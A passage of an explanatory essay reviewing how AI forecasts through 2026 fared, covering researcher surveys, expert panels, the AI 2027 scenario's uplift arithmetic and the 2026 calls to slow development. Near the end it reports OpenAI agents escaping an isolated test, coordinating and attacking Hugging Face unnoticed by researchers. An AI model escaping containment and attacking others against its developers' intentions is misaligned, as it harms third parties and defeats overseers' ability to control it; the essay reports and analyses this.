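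Researchers' forecasts about mathematics were much less accurate. In 2016 the median researcher who named a year expected it to take 50 years for AI to regularly think up and prove theorems good enough for top journals. In 2023 researchers expected AI to take another 27 years to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the median forecast in December 2024 at about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

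The 2024 respondents had therefore predicted that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem 12 years after machines could do every task better than people. Both predictions could be right, because an AI could be better than mathematicians and still need decades to solve a problem that had defeated them for a century. But few respondents are likely to have considered the two answers together.

Researchers underestimated AI most in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. They also expected progress to come later than it did in coding, where a computer can test the result. If anything, they were too optimistic about AI learning Go from few examples.

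### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public for forecasts about AI that can later be checked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that nearly all the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Experts disagreed widely, and while a quarter gave at least 81%, another quarter gave 30% or less.

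Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared forecasts by its members, himself and others with what had happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
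| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at a yearly rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were too low, but most people's were even lower. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

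He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the score, so the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. AI can therefore score close to zero on a test a year or two before nearly solving it.

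The results are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's test performance and sales. But the five rows of the table are not independent, because much the same models produced all of them, and one unexpectedly good generation of models could beat every forecast. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by 2026, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

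### AI 2027 and the speed of coding

The best-known forecast based on AI-assisted programming is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four others published in April 2025. In it, coding agents speed up research at a leading AI company, and the research produces better agents, which speed it up further. In early 2026 the company is finding better algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. By March 2027 it has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and systems far beyond human ability follow within months.

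The scenario's broad direction was right. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's Claude Code said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. The scenario even underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's yearly revenue was about $65 billion.

The speed-up in research came more slowly than in the scenario. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that by April AI had made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but had sped up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20%. He thought better algorithms accounted for 60 to 80% of that progress. If all of the speed-up came through algorithms, companies were improving them 19 to 33% faster than they would have without AI, compared with 50% faster in the scenario.

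In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, judged that AI had advanced at about two-thirds of the pace the scenario described, and moved its forecast for human-level AI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer. Later in the year the group raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90% of the scenario's. It also said it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario began.

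In that later update, the group forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version assumes that the *extra* output from AI, which is uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The extra output (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how this time changes with present uplift if his other two estimates stay the same.

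| Uplift now | Source of the estimate | Months until an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's lower bound, from METR's second productivity trial | 44 |
| 1.6 | Greenblatt's estimate for engineering | 25 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 |

The evidence on how much AI helps programmers is poor, yet different estimates of it move the forecast date by more than two and a half years. The five-month doubling time is also uncertain. It relies on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported their own productivity gains from AI, and Kokotajlo lengthened it partly because researchers he respected thought growth was slower.

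The group found that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and METR's time horizons gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement justifies only a modest increase in confidence, because the three methods share the same larger model and the same people chose the numbers. The group acknowledged that it might have unknowingly favoured its existing views.

By November Kokotajlo had returned to the original date, writing that the intelligence explosion would come "in 2027 after all". Within about nine months, the forecast had moved several years later and back again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the remark among reactions from the weeks around METR's report on Anthropic.

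### The calls to slow down in 2026

Many researchers were worried about automated AI research before these events. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than company staff that it would lead to explosive AI progress.

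More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development and for outside evaluation of models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him.

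Amodei's second essay, in November, was more specific about AI that builds AI. It proposed a law under which a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The delay would give people more time to check each model, but whether two or three months would be enough depends on how well the checks work. Governments could also block risky training, though Amodei opposed a general pause.

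SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, because any of them could stop alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate is considerably more pessimistic than the typical researcher's 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey, because the survey question had no deadline and included permanent loss of power as well as extinction.

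The researcher Paul Christiano said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By November, when he was on OpenAI's board, he thought there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. *Mother Jones* describes that timing as an outlier even among people who fear such disasters, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

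People who speak publicly are not a random sample. SMARTmania describes interviews with current and former AI company staff in which the interviewers acknowledged that they had found people through their own contacts and included too many safety researchers. Portfolio also reports a broader survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their greatest worry about AI in their own words. Only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence. The other 97% did not necessarily consider that threat negligible, since someone can take a 10% chance of disaster seriously and still worry more about misinformation.

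### Slow adoption and regulatory capture

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. A new ability first has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Regulation and caution slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. On this view, a sudden rise in test scores need not bring a sudden rise in harm, and society has time to adapt.

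Much of what has happened since supports them. Although models were far better than forecasters expected, AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 and had caused no large change in output or employment. Observer reports that shopping agents from large AI companies had disappointing results, even though agents were doing well at coding and research.

The argument that slow adoption limits AI's risks is less reassuring about AI research. AI companies build their own tools, and their staff are used to changing how they work. OpenAI's use of agents per researcher rose more than tenfold between May and October 2026. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers also doesn't have to wait for the hospital to adopt it. Slow adoption therefore protects society more against harms that come from widespread use, such as job losses, than against harms that start inside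 an AI company or with a small group of attackers.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the motives behind Amodei's November proposals and called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators and compliance staff more easily than a new competitor can. It matters for how to write such a law and how far to trust Anthropic's statements, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. METR's review of Anthropic also found an acceleration, although sceptics can fairly withhold judgement because of the missing evidence.

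### What changed people's minds

The surveys are poor evidence that either Go or early coding assistants changed researchers' views of the future. Forecast dates in the first survey after AlphaGo's win were later than in previous surveys. OpenAI introduced Codex in 2021 and DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022, but the forecast date in the 2022 survey was only one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. Some individuals did react to AlphaGo, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had already been warning about AI for years.

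The evidence that ChatGPT shifted expectations about timing is much stronger. The 2022 survey took place a few months before ChatGPT's release and the next one about a year after, and the forecast date for human-level AI moved more between these two surveys than between any other consecutive pair. The surveys can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of GPT-4, rival chatbots or the public letters on AI safety that appeared in the same period. AI Impacts also invited people from six publication venues instead of two for the later survey, though Grace and colleagues found this made no notable difference.

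The 2023 survey suggests that researchers changed their general impression of AI more than their view of particular abilities. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. A chatbot that anyone could talk to may have made human-level AI easier to imagine without changing what researchers expected on most specific tasks.

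The July break-in at Hugging Face is a more likely cause of the alarm of 2026 than any test result. OpenAI's agents had escaped an isolated test and attacked the company without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, people who expected AI to end in catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until the events of that summer brought their fears to the public.

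The break-in was also a different kind of evidence from milestones such as winning at Go or writing a program, which show what AI can do. It showed that agents would act against their developers' intentions when they had the chance, and that a leading company could fail to notice. The argument that fast progress leads to severe harm usually has to assume both.

Still, the timing alone doesn't prove that the break-in caused the warnings. *Pacing the Frontier* came out within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and its demands were about automated research. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he emphasised how powerful the next systems would be and how recklessly companies were racing to build them. Both suggest that concern about the pace of development was already strong and that the break-in gave it a larger audience.

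AI's progress in mathematics produced the largest forecasting errors, but there is less evidence that it changed views about danger. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. He had suspected that having new ideas would be much harder for AI than answering hard questions with known answers, but the results showed that the gap was smaller than he thought. They clearly changed his mind about what AI can do, but not about whether people can control it.

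The November warnings were more directly linked to AI-assisted programming. Mother Jones called METR's report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence behind them. In that report, METR attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI. The report came out after the July letter and the September resignations and essays, so it cannot explain them. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

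No large survey has yet measured how coding agents affected researchers' opinions, because the latest AI Impacts data are from December 2024. The technology publication Cybernews ran a small poll in October 2026, after the break-in. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% of the 103 researchers polled found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. The poll had no earlier round, so it can't show whether those researchers would have answered differently a year before.
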